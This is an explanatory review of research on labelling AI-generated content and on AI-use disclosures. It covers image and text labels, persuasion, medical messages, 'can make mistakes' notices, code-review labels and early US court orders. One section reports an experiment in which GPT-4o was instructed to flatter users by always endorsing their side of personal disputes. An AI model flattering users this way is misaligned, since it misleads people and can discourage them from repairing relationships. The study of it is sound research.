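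| Post | Thinking harder about every post | Thinking harder about labelled posts | Taking the label as a sign of falsehood | Result with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made picture, false claim | More correct | More correct | More correct | Up about 3 points |
| AI-made picture, true claim | More correct | More correct | Fewer correct | Down about 5 points |
| Human-made picture, false claim | More correct | No change | Fewer correct | Down about 3 points |
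| Human-made picture, true claim | More correct | No change | More correct | No detectable change |

The last column compares everyone who saw labels, correct or not, with the group that saw none. The paper gives percentages only for false claims with AI-made pictures. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture was labeled and 82.1% when it was not. The other figures are rough estimates from the coefficients of the paper's statistical model.

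The results clearly support the idea that people took the label as a sign of falsehood. Labels led people to reject more false claims with AI-made pictures, as lawmakers hoped, but also to reject more true claims with such pictures and to accept more false claims with human-made ones. If people had been thinking harder about the claims, they should not have made more of either mistake.

Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell true claims from false ones, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Response bias (c) did not detectably change. The gain and the loss on false claims roughly cancelled out, so most of the fall in sensitivity came from true claims that people stopped believing. The fall was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and the researchers had expected no change if people simply followed the labels. The experiment is therefore better evidence that labels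 failed to improve people's judgment than that they harmed it.

Participants also rejected true claims more readily than they accepted false ones (c averaged 0.47 across all groups), so underreliance was already their more common mistake. Labels on AI-made pictures made it even more common.

### A label with no connection to the truth

Half of the claims with AI-made pictures were true, as were half of those with human-made pictures, so the label did not indicate whether a claim was true. Nobody could have improved their score just by following the labels, though they could have if the labels had prompted them to think. The court clerk described earlier would be in the same position if AI-assisted and other filings had the same error rate.

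Real social media may differ from the experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough true claims with realistic AI-made pictures on fact-checking sites, so they rewrote the captions of false posts to make them true. Fact-checking sites mostly cover falsehoods, so we can't infer from this shortage how often AI-made pictures accompany true claims elsewhere. But if most AI-made pictures on social media accompany false claims, treating an AI label as a sign of falsehood could be a sensible shortcut.

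Suppose a feed contains 200 false claims and 20 true claims with AI-made pictures, and 100 false claims with human-made pictures. If labels changed people's answers by as much as they did in the experiment, a reader would correctly reject 6 more of the false claims with AI-made pictures. She would also wrongly reject 1 more true claim and wrongly accept 3 more false claims with human-made pictures, for a net gain of 2 correct answers. If the feed had only 100 false claims with AI-made pictures, she would gain 3 correct answers and lose 4. The value of the label therefore depends on what people use AI-made pictures for, which will differ between platforms and change over time.

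### When the labels were wrong

Labelling systems miss a lot of AI content. Most platforms rely at least partly on users to declare it, and a screenshot of a picture doesn't keep the metadata that records its origin. In one experiment, people who saw some wrong labels kept following the labels. A third of the AI-made pictures they saw had no label, so they believed more of the claims with AI-made pictures than the correctly labelled group did, whether the claims were true or false. The researchers detected no difference for claims with human-made pictures.

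People were also poor at noticing the errors. Of those who saw some wrong labels, 72% said they had noticed AI-made pictures without a label, compared with 67% of those whose labels were all correct. The question may have led some people to say yes, but the similar percentages are little evidence that people could tell a reliable labelling system from an unreliable one.

Even so, about three-quarters of the participants who saw labels wanted them on real platforms. In the researchers' earlier focus groups with 18 people, one participant liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not", and people in the experiment seem to have used them that way.

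### What people infer from a missing label

When some content carries an AI label, people may become more confident that unlabeled content is genuine, which researchers call the implied authenticity effect. This could explain why people in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment believed more false claims that came with human-made pictures. The researchers also suggest another explanation, that labels drew people's attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as real photographs with misleading captions.

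Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for the effect directly in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. They showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve posts and asked whether the event in each picture had really happened. Six pictures were news photographs of real events. The other six were AI-made or AI-altered and came from a fact-checking team's cases, such as a picture of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. The groups that saw labels saw them on three of these six pictures, chosen at random.

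Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. It rose by 0.024 for real photographs, where belief was correct, and by an estimated 0.011 for unlabelled AI pictures, where belief was mistaken. The increase for AI pictures could have been due to chance. Going by these estimates, most of the increase in belief made people's answers more accurate, but the study was too small to establish that the effects on real and AI pictures differed.

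The German experiment produced a better result for labels than Höltervennhoff and colleagues obtained, probably because the pictures were different. Its real photographs showed real events, so people who assumed that an unlabeled picture showed something that had happened were usually right. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, half of the human-made pictures accompanied a false claim, so the same assumption misled people.

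The size of the effect varies across other studies. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labelling only some of the AI-made pictures made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made people less likely to believe the posts and less willing to share them, even when the claims were true.

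*It Works When It Works*, which also tested political images, found an overall effect close to zero, apparently because two reactions cancelled out. Seeing labelled AI images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic but also made people more suspicious in general. In the main experiment, people understood that the label meant less human involvement, but the label did not change how true they thought the images were or whether they intended to share or comment on them. These participants seem to have judged the images' truth separately from their origin, as the wording of an AI label implies they should.

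Pawelczyk and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of fact-checking labels by Pennycook and others. In that study, putting warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief the warnings caused. Adding a "Verified" label to headlines that had passed a check removed the increase, because a missing warning no longer looked like approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label in the same way. But unlike "Verified", "Human-made" would indicate only where content came from, not that it had been checked, so it could make a misleading caption on a real photograph more convincing.

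### Labels on text

A label might affect text differently, because text has no picture that readers could mistake for evidence. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a news article on 3,861 British adults drawn from a random sample of addresses. Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, so this sample represents the wider public better. The article described universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and looked like a page from the BBC's website. For some readers, it ended with an "AI" icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it.

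The label lowered readers' ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Readers who saw it were also slightly less interested in learning about the policy, but no less likely to support it and no more worried about online misinformation. Some versions of the article gave only the policy's benefits and others also gave its possible drawbacks, but the researchers did not compare accurate articles with inaccurate ones, so the experiment cannot show whether the label helped readers notice errors.

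In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) asked whether a label stops AI-written arguments from changing people's minds. They showed each of 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message and others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

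The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by almost exactly the same amount with the AI label as with no label, and the data rule out a difference of more than about two points either way. The label also had no detectable effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so disbelief in the label cannot explain the lack of a detectable effect.

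The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so a reader who found a sound argument equally persuasive with and without the label was not being misled. This result therefore doesn't show that labelling failed. The study would have had to include bad arguments as well to test whether labels protect people from them.

### Why the experiments disagree

In an experiment in China, an AI label narrowed the credibility gap between accurate and false posts, when a useful label would have widened it. The 433 participants read eight posts on food safety and disease prevention in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. GPT-4 had written all of them, four accurate and four false. Each post had a random chance of carrying a red notice saying that software had detected AI-generated content. The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point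 scale, but it raised the credibility of false ones.

The researchers suggest that people associate machines with objectivity, which raised the ratings of false posts, and with coldness, which lowered the ratings of accurate ones. They also point to generally favourable attitudes towards AI in China. The study tested neither explanation, and it isn't obvious why objectivity should help only false posts. Another possible explanation is how the posts were chosen. The researchers had used a trial run to pick accurate posts that people found credible and false ones that they doubted. If the notice made readers less sure of their first impressions, ratings of both would have moved towards the middle.

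In the Chinese experiment, the notice lowered ratings of accurate posts more among people with more negative views of AI. Gallegos and colleagues found that older Americans responded less favourably to a message when it was attributed to an AI expert rather than a human expert, but most other differences between people did not matter.

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news. They expected the label to lower perceived accuracy more among people who read the explanation, but it lowered it less. Their figures imply a drop of about 0.08 points in that group, compared with about 0.24 among those who had not read it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when just over half of the people asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Far more people use it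 now, so the label's effect may well have shrunk.

Wording probably explains some of the differences too. Gallegos and colleagues credited their messages to an "expert AI model", which may have reassured readers in a way that Wang and colleagues' "ChatGPT" did not. Readers also guess at what a short label leaves out. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes earlier research that linked scepticism about labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. In those experiments, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, including headlines that humans had written. Labelling a reporter's headline that a newspaper had only used AI to shorten could therefore make it seem less accurate, even if an editor had checked every word.

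Of the four explanations, the choice of material matters most for judging whether labels work, because only experiments with both true and false items can show whether labels help people judge better or just make them more cautious. No experiment has varied topic, wording, attitudes and material together, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement each explains.

### Whether readers notice the label

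Labels can only help people who see them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, with either the original news photograph or a closely matching AI-generated image. In some versions, a line under the picture named the photographer or AI tool that had produced it. The researchers then asked participants whether the picture was AI-generated.

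| What readers saw | Share who said the image was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with credit | 42.9% |
| AI-made picture, no label | 45.8% |
| AI-made picture with label | 51.6% |

People spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, yet the label raised the share of correct answers by only about 6 percentage points. The question had no "not sure" option, so many people were probably guessing. If those who missed the label guessed the same way as those who were shown none, only about one reader in nine can have noticed, remembered and believed it. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, nearly everyone registered who the author was supposed to be. Experiments that make sure participants see the label may therefore overstate the effect of a small line under a picture on a real website.

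Adena and colleagues also offered readers the publisher's weekly newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group asked for it, and neither the label nor the AI-made picture had a detectable effect. People who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when they had seen the real photograph. The researchers conclude that these beliefs caused this difference in demand. But they did not assign the beliefs at random, and people who already distrusted the publisher might have been more likely to suspect that its pictures were AI-made.

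### Naming the harm instead of the process

A platform could label what is wrong with a post instead of the tool that made it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post containing an AI-made picture that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. The post had no label, a label about process such as "AI-generated", a label about harm such as "False", or a label combining the two.

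All the labels reduced belief in the posts' claims. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, although the difference between "AI-generated" and "False" could have been due to chance. In the second, a label saying that the picture was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Adding the warning reduced belief further, but the combined effect was no larger than the sum of the two messages' separate effects.

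Pawelczyk and colleagues found no such advantage. Their "Misleading" label, which also mentioned AI, lowered belief by 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "AI-generated". They suggest that people treated both labels as a general signal to be careful and paid little attention to the wording. Their experiment used German speakers and took place more than a year later, so language or greater familiarity with AI could also explain why their result differs.

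In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the label "AI-generated" had no detectable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post, while the labels that did not mention AI made them less likely to say they would share or like it. None of the labels made people more likely to say they would look for more information, and in the first experiment the labels that did not mention AI made them less likely to. Some may have decided that a post marked "False" was not worth looking into. These were stated intentions, though, and people may behave differently on a real platform.

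Even if harm labels work better, they can't simply replace use disclosures. A platform can attach "AI-generated" automatically when it finds a watermark, but someone has to check the claim before the platform can honestly attach "False". Most of the value comes from that check. Wittenberg and colleagues tested their labels only on misleading pictures, so their results don't show how much damage a "False" or "Misleading" label would do if attached to an accurate post.

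### Whether more detail leads to more checking

More detailed labels might at least correct the impression that AI did everything. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people rated detailed labels on AI-made images as clearer, more informative and more trustworthy than basic ones, and engaged with the images equally with either type of label. These ratings don't show whether detailed labels improve people's judgment.

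Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, directly measured source checking in a small laboratory study. Participants read twelve short news articles, four in each of three sessions. After each article, they could use a token to see its source, and the researchers told them tokens were limited. The first session had no disclosures. In the other two, some participants saw one line about AI use and others saw a paragraph with a description of what AI had done, a statement that a human had reviewed the article, and an address for reporting errors.

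| Disclosure | Articles whose source people checked | People who would subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 46% | 28% |

This is the most encouraging evidence in these experiments that a disclosure can increase scrutiny, but it is weak. The clearest increase was for political articles, where people checked 54% with a detailed disclosure and 37% without one. The session without disclosures always came first, so people may have checked more later because they had become used to the tokens they spent on checks. In interviews, 22 of the 34 people in the analysis said they had spent a token out of interest in the topic, and only four mentioned the use of AI. The analysis also left out six people who had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, although the researchers had told everyone to read it.

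Detailed disclosures also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, even though they included an assurance that a human had reviewed the text. They did not lower trust in political articles. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version, mostly because it seemed more transparent. Many of the others wanted a short notice that they could open for more information, but the study did not test whether anyone would open it.

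Participants in this study also learned much less from checking a source than a real reader would. Those who spent a token saw only the original news organisation's logo and headline, which is not enough to verify an article's details. The researchers had also generated the articles from real news stories without planting any errors, so the study could not test whether people who checked sources were better at spotting false stories.

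## Do notices and warnings stop people following bad AI advice?

A chatbot can give bad advice without getting any facts wrong. If someone describes a quarrel with a friend and the chatbot assures her that she behaved reasonably, she may never apologise. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an on-screen notice protects people from it.

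### A chatbot that always took the user's side

All 2,610 participants had been through a dispute similar to one of four examples, such as leaving someone out or making someone uncomfortable. Each discussed their own dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable.

One group saw no banner above the chat. A second saw a banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that such agreement harms people's relationships and well-being. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and judged whether they had been in the right. They also said how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about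 themselves.

The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner.

| Outcome | "This chatbot is AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | No detectable change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No detectable change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
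| Likelihood of using it again | No detectable change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief in being right | −0.05 (could be chance) | −0.08 (could be chance) | −0.09 (could be chance) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 (could be chance) | +0.06 (could be chance) | −0.01 (could be chance) |

The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. It resembles the notice that California's SB 243 requires when a user might otherwise mistake a companion chatbot for a person. But these participants presumably already knew they were talking to a machine, so the experiment can't show whether the notice would help someone who didn't.

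The two flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not detectably change their belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the conflict. These results differ less than the paper's title suggests, though. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance that an effect smaller than 0.15 would not matter, but their data can't rule out that the warnings lowered people's belief that they were right by 0.19 or 0.20. The best estimates, 0.08 and 0.09, are not much smaller than the fall in perceived objectivity. The warnings may therefore have slightly weakened that belief, but there is less sign that they affected willingness to repair the conflict.

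Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three reasons why lower trust did not change people's decisions. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, which would fit the finding that neither warning detectably reduced that feeling. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that it is happening to them. Finally, a warning may make people think they understand how the system works, which earlier research has linked to greater reliance on AI advice. The study did not test these explanations against each other.

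Everyone in the experiment used the flattering chatbot, so the results don't show how much influence the flattery had for a warning to remove. Earlier experiments that included a non-flattering chatbot had found that flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts. The researchers also couldn't know who was at fault in each quarrel. Someone who had behaved well and refused to apologise may have made the right decision, so the experiment measured the chatbot's influence rather than overreliance.

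### Telling patients that AI wrote the message

Medical messages are easier to mark as right or wrong, but most studies of AI disclosure to patients have not marked them. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in late 2023. Members read replies to invented patient messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a scan that might show cancer. Doctors had written some replies and GPT-3.5 the others. The researchers then randomly told members that a clinician had written the reply, that AI had written it, or nothing about who wrote it, regardless of the true author.

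Patients were more satisfied with the replies that AI had actually written, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, probably because these were longer and more detailed. But when the researchers said that AI was the author, satisfaction was 0.13 points lower than when they named a clinician, and 0.09 points lower than when they gave no author. This drop did not detectably depend on how serious the topic was. Patients still reported being satisfied in 78% of responses with the AI disclosure, compared with 81% without any disclosure.

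These results suggest that a clinic would lose little goodwill by disclosing AI use. They don't show whether the disclosure would help patients catch mistakes, because physicians had checked the AI replies for accuracy before participants saw them. Participants rated their satisfaction, the usefulness of the reply and how cared for they felt, but they never had to decide whether to follow a wrong instruction.

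Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of 142 people and a laboratory study of 40. Participants trusted AI-written health information more than text by human professionals, but they trusted either kind more when it was labelled as the work of a human professional. In the laboratory, participants' eye movements and pupil size also varied with the label. These indicate scrutiny more directly than trust ratings do, but someone can look at a text differently without checking it. The study did not compare accurate and inaccurate information.

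In one experiment, an AI label made people learn slightly less from accurate health advice. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 American adults four real social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on topics such as melanoma and antibiotics. People who were told that AI had generated or edited the posts rated them 0.18 points less credible on a seven-point scale and answered fewer questions about them correctly.

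Long and colleagues describe the loss as 17% less learning, but their statistical model implies 17% lower odds of a correct answer, which is a smaller effect. Participants answered 79% of the questions correctly overall, so the loss was roughly three percentage points. The disclosure therefore made sound advice a little less effective, with no detectable change in how often people clicked a link for more information. The CDC would still have a reason to disclose early if it used AI, because people who learned only afterwards that it had supposedly hidden its AI use trusted it half a point less than those who knew from the start.

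An AI disclosure could make some patients more willing to follow a message, including a wrong one. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) compared advice credited to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. Participants found the human nurse more credible but generally considered the AI advice competent, and people sceptical of conventional medicine may have viewed it more favourably.

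Patients need help with wrong medical advice from AI. In MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 people rated doctors' answers from an online health service and AI answers that physicians had classed as accurate or inaccurate. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors' answers and were at least as inclined to follow them, even though the inaccurate advice was potentially harmful.

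But lower trust would not solve every problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with help from AI models. On their own, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The models' answers were often good enough, but something went wrong in the exchange between person and model. A notice that AI wrote the answers would probably not have fixed that.

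### Saying that a doctor was involved

Participants in the MIT Media Lab study trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers told them the answers came from a doctor. The extra trust was deserved, but the same statement could also make people trust inaccurate answers more. The project's summary reports the effect only for accurate ones.

Adding a doctor's name to an AI disclosure may not restore all the credibility that the disclosure removes. According to the website DHInsights, participants in the same study did not give higher ratings to answers from a "doctor assisted by AI". In an earlier study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people read identical advice credited to a human physician, to AI or to both. They considered it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when AI was credited, even alongside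 a physician.

Patients seem to like disclosures that name their doctor. When Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 of their participants to rank five possible disclosures, the most popular, with 33% of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". That wording could describe a message whose spelling a computer corrected or a complete AI draft that Dr. T. barely read. It may therefore reassure patients without telling them how much the doctor checked.

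Patients may be just as reassured when no author is named. The Duke patients were about equally satisfied whether the researchers named a clinician as the author or named nobody. Cavalier and colleagues suggest that people assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a California patient whose clinic omits the disclaimer because a clinician has reviewed the draft will probably think a clinician wrote it.

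None of these experiments added the words "reviewed by a clinician" to some AI-drafted messages and compared how many right and wrong ones people accepted. It is therefore unknown whether such a statement increases overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues plausibly argue that promoting an AI tool as already vetted invites people to treat its answers as checked.

In the earlier example, a clinic's patients act on 18 of the 20 mistakes in every 1,000 messages. A statement that clinicians review the messages might raise acceptance of all messages from 90% to 98%. If the clinicians catch half of the mistakes, the statement does no harm overall, because patients act on only about 10 mistakes and follow more of the correct messages. If the clinicians approve everything without reading it, the statement does harm, because patients act on nearly 20. Patients could not tell whether the clinicians had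 read the messages.

### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Many chatbots carry a general risk warning, but most people already know what it tells them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans, conducted in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. In the survey, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they checked its output at least some of the time, though people may exaggerate how often they check.

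Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the words they found helpful or unhelpful in sample notices. People disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results and giving feedback. A familiar warning could still be a useful reminder when someone is making a decision, and several experiments have tested this.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. Students then read feedback, credited to ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had rejected. Some also saw a prominent copy of ChatGPT's notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it.

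The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier research, so there may have been little trust for the notice to reduce. Kıyak and colleagues deliberately wrote cases that fitted both diagnoses, so a student who followed ChatGPT was not necessarily wrong. The trial therefore tested whether the notice made students less willing to take advice, not whether it helped them reject errors.

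*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same notice with misleading material. In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, some participants read a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The article shifted readers' answers to later questions about the economy, and the notice did not detectably reduce that shift. Naming ChatGPT instead of a human author in the byline also had no detectable effect, so disclosing AI use offered no clear protection.

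Some readers first saw a longer passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and invent false claims. The passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not detectably reduce the article's influence on them. Spearing and colleagues suggest that these readers had become more sceptical but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the argument. Similarly, a patient who distrusts an AI-drafted message could still fail to find its errors if she has no laboratory report to compare it with.

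*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports more encouraging results from an experiment with a notice that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". About 400 Americans answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated how many beans were in two jars. They gave their own answers, saw good or bad advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. For one group, the researchers added the notice to every piece of advice. For another, they highlighted the words the model had given a low probability, as a sign of uncertainty.

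The table covers the admission questions on which the advice differed from a person's first answer. The values of d′ and c come from applying the standard formulas to the study's rates.

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Advice with reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |

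With the reminder, people followed less of the wrong advice and no less of the correct advice, which is consistent with better judgment. But the improvement was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated. The share of correct final answers did not detectably rise. On the bean jars, the reminder did not detectably improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

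It is also unclear how the reminder worked. The researchers had chosen tasks that a search engine would not solve, so people could check the advice only by thinking again. The reminder added less time than the other changes the study tested. Its wording may have mattered, because it gave people an instruction, which is what Kelley and colleagues' respondents preferred. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that people may learn to ignore a message that appears with every answer. Participants saw the reminder only four times, but a daily chatbot user might see it thousands of times a year.

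### Warnings about a particular answer

A warning attached to a particular answer can be evidence that the answer is wrong if the warning is accurate, whereas a general notice appears on right and wrong answers alike. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, people followed less of the wrong advice when they saw highlighted words. They seem to have followed less of the correct advice too, although that change could have been due to chance. The highlighting mostly made people more cautious. It was specific, but it did not reliably show which answers were wrong, because a model can give a low probability to a word in a correct answer and a high one to a word in a wrong answer.

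Corrections give readers better evidence than general warnings do. In Spearing and colleagues' second experiment, 620 people took part, and a new article arguing for trickle-down economics included invented experts and statistics. Some readers then saw a 77-word correction. It said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. A general passage about AI's failings reduced it by an estimated 0.25, which could have been due to chance. The difference was too small to show that the correction worked better. The article had no detectable influence on readers who saw both.

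Blanchard and colleagues reached a similar view after reviewing 18 studies of how people use AI advice. General warnings were among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt, but had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources did more to reduce reliance on incorrect answers, probably because the sources made answers easier to check. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In one study, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task.

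Descriptions of typical failures may suit a clinic better than corrections, because the clinic would need only a record of past mistakes to write them. A correction requires someone to have already found the mistake, and a clinic that knew the potassium figure was wrong would simply change it. If the clinic's model sometimes copied figures from an old blood test, the clinic could use the notice to tell the patient to compare the date in the message with the date on her laboratory report.

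## Do professionals check more carefully when AI use must be declared?

Professionals who review other people's work are better able than patients to find mistakes in it. A software engineer can trace what each line of code does, and a lawyer can look up every case an opponent cites. If declaring AI use makes anyone check more carefully, it should be these professionals, because they know how to check and checking is part of their job.

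### Engineers reviewing labelled code

In code review, an engineer reads a colleague's proposed change and approves it, comments on it or asks for corrections. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI label changes how engineers do this. The 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file.

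Some passages had a heading saying that an AI tool called CodeForgeAI had generated them. The tool did not exist, and the code came from versions of open-source projects from before ChatGPT and similar tools were released. Each passage had the heading for half of the participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same code with and without it.

An eye tracker recorded how long people's eyes rested on each passage and how far their eyes jumped between rests. Longer jumps suggest that someone is skimming rather than reading line by line.

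The engineers looked at labelled passages for longer. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds on average, they spent roughly 5 seconds more. On a 25-line passage they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. The label made little difference on very short or simple passages. Many of the engineers said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the length of their eye jumps did not detectably change. Khojah and colleagues conclude that the label led the engineers to spend more time on the code but not to read it more closely.

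That may be too pessimistic, because eye jumps are only an indirect sign of care and the time spent looking matters too. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers who looked longer at faulty code tended to find more faults. They planted faults in every file in their own experiment, so they could have tested whether the extra seconds helped, but they did not score how many faults each person found. They also told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The experiment therefore shows more scrutiny of one kind, but not whether it led to better decisions.

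The label also contained more than a disclosure of AI use would. It gave the prompt (the instruction that had supposedly produced the code), and the editor highlighted the whole passage. In interviews, 14 of the 32 engineers said they had used the prompt. Some compared the code with it to see whether the tool had done what its user asked, and others read it as an explanation of the code. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from comparing the code with the prompt, which engineers could not have done with a bare statement that AI wrote the code.

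People looked for different faults depending on what they already believed about AI. Twenty engineers said they had judged all the code the same way, but twelve had changed their criteria for labelled passages. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for untidy or inconsistent code, while those who trusted it less looked for faulty logic. One test manager expected humans to make more logical errors than AI, and reported paying little attention to labelled code unless there was time to spare. A label that prompts people to look for a particular fault helps only if AI code tends to have that fault.

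The estimates for individual passages are very imprecise because there were 32 participants and their reading speeds varied a lot. The engineers also worked in a quiet room, on short files, with no automated tests. In real reviews they would have tests and might rely on them. Each review also had a time limit, so extra attention to labelled code could have left less for the rest of the file.

Khojah and colleagues describe two older experiments that also found that people's attention shifts when they believe a machine wrote the code. In one, by Bertram and others, reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests, and the length of their eye jumps again stayed about the same. In the other, by Tang and others, developers who knew an AI assistant had written the code searched it more and switched more often between code and comments.

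Khojah and colleagues attribute part of their result to vague instructions. Many software companies tell engineers to be especially careful with AI-generated code but don't explain how, so engineers improvise. The journal reviewers who saw authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures had the same difficulty. Khojah and colleagues want companies to define the checks engineers should make and to limit how much AI-generated code arrives at once.

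### The first court orders

American courts increasingly require lawyers to make declarations about their use of AI. A lawyer who has to sign one might check her filing more carefully beforehand, and the judge or opposing lawyer who reads it might check the filing more carefully afterwards.

The rules began after The New York Times reported on 27 May 2023 that lawyers in New York had filed papers citing six cases that appeared not to exist. One of the lawyers had used ChatGPT for research. Chatbots sometimes invent cases with plausible names, references and quotations, an error known as a hallucination. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), an article in the legal journal *Judicature*, describes how judges responded.

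Three days after the newspaper story, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal district court in northern Texas issued the first order. Anyone appearing before him had to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing, or that a human would check whatever it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Lawyers filed this certificate at the start of a case, before writing most of the documents it covered. It was therefore a promise to check, and a judge could not treat it as evidence that someone had checked a later brief.

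By 8 June, three more federal judges had each issued a different order. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania required lawyers to disclose any use of AI, generative or not, and to certify that every citation was accurate. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois required them to disclose which AI tool they had used and how, but relied on existing rules to ensure that someone had read the cases. Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade required them to identify the passages AI had helped to draft. He also required a certificate about confidentiality rather than accuracy, because he worried that lawyers would give chatbots their clients' or opponents' confidential business information.

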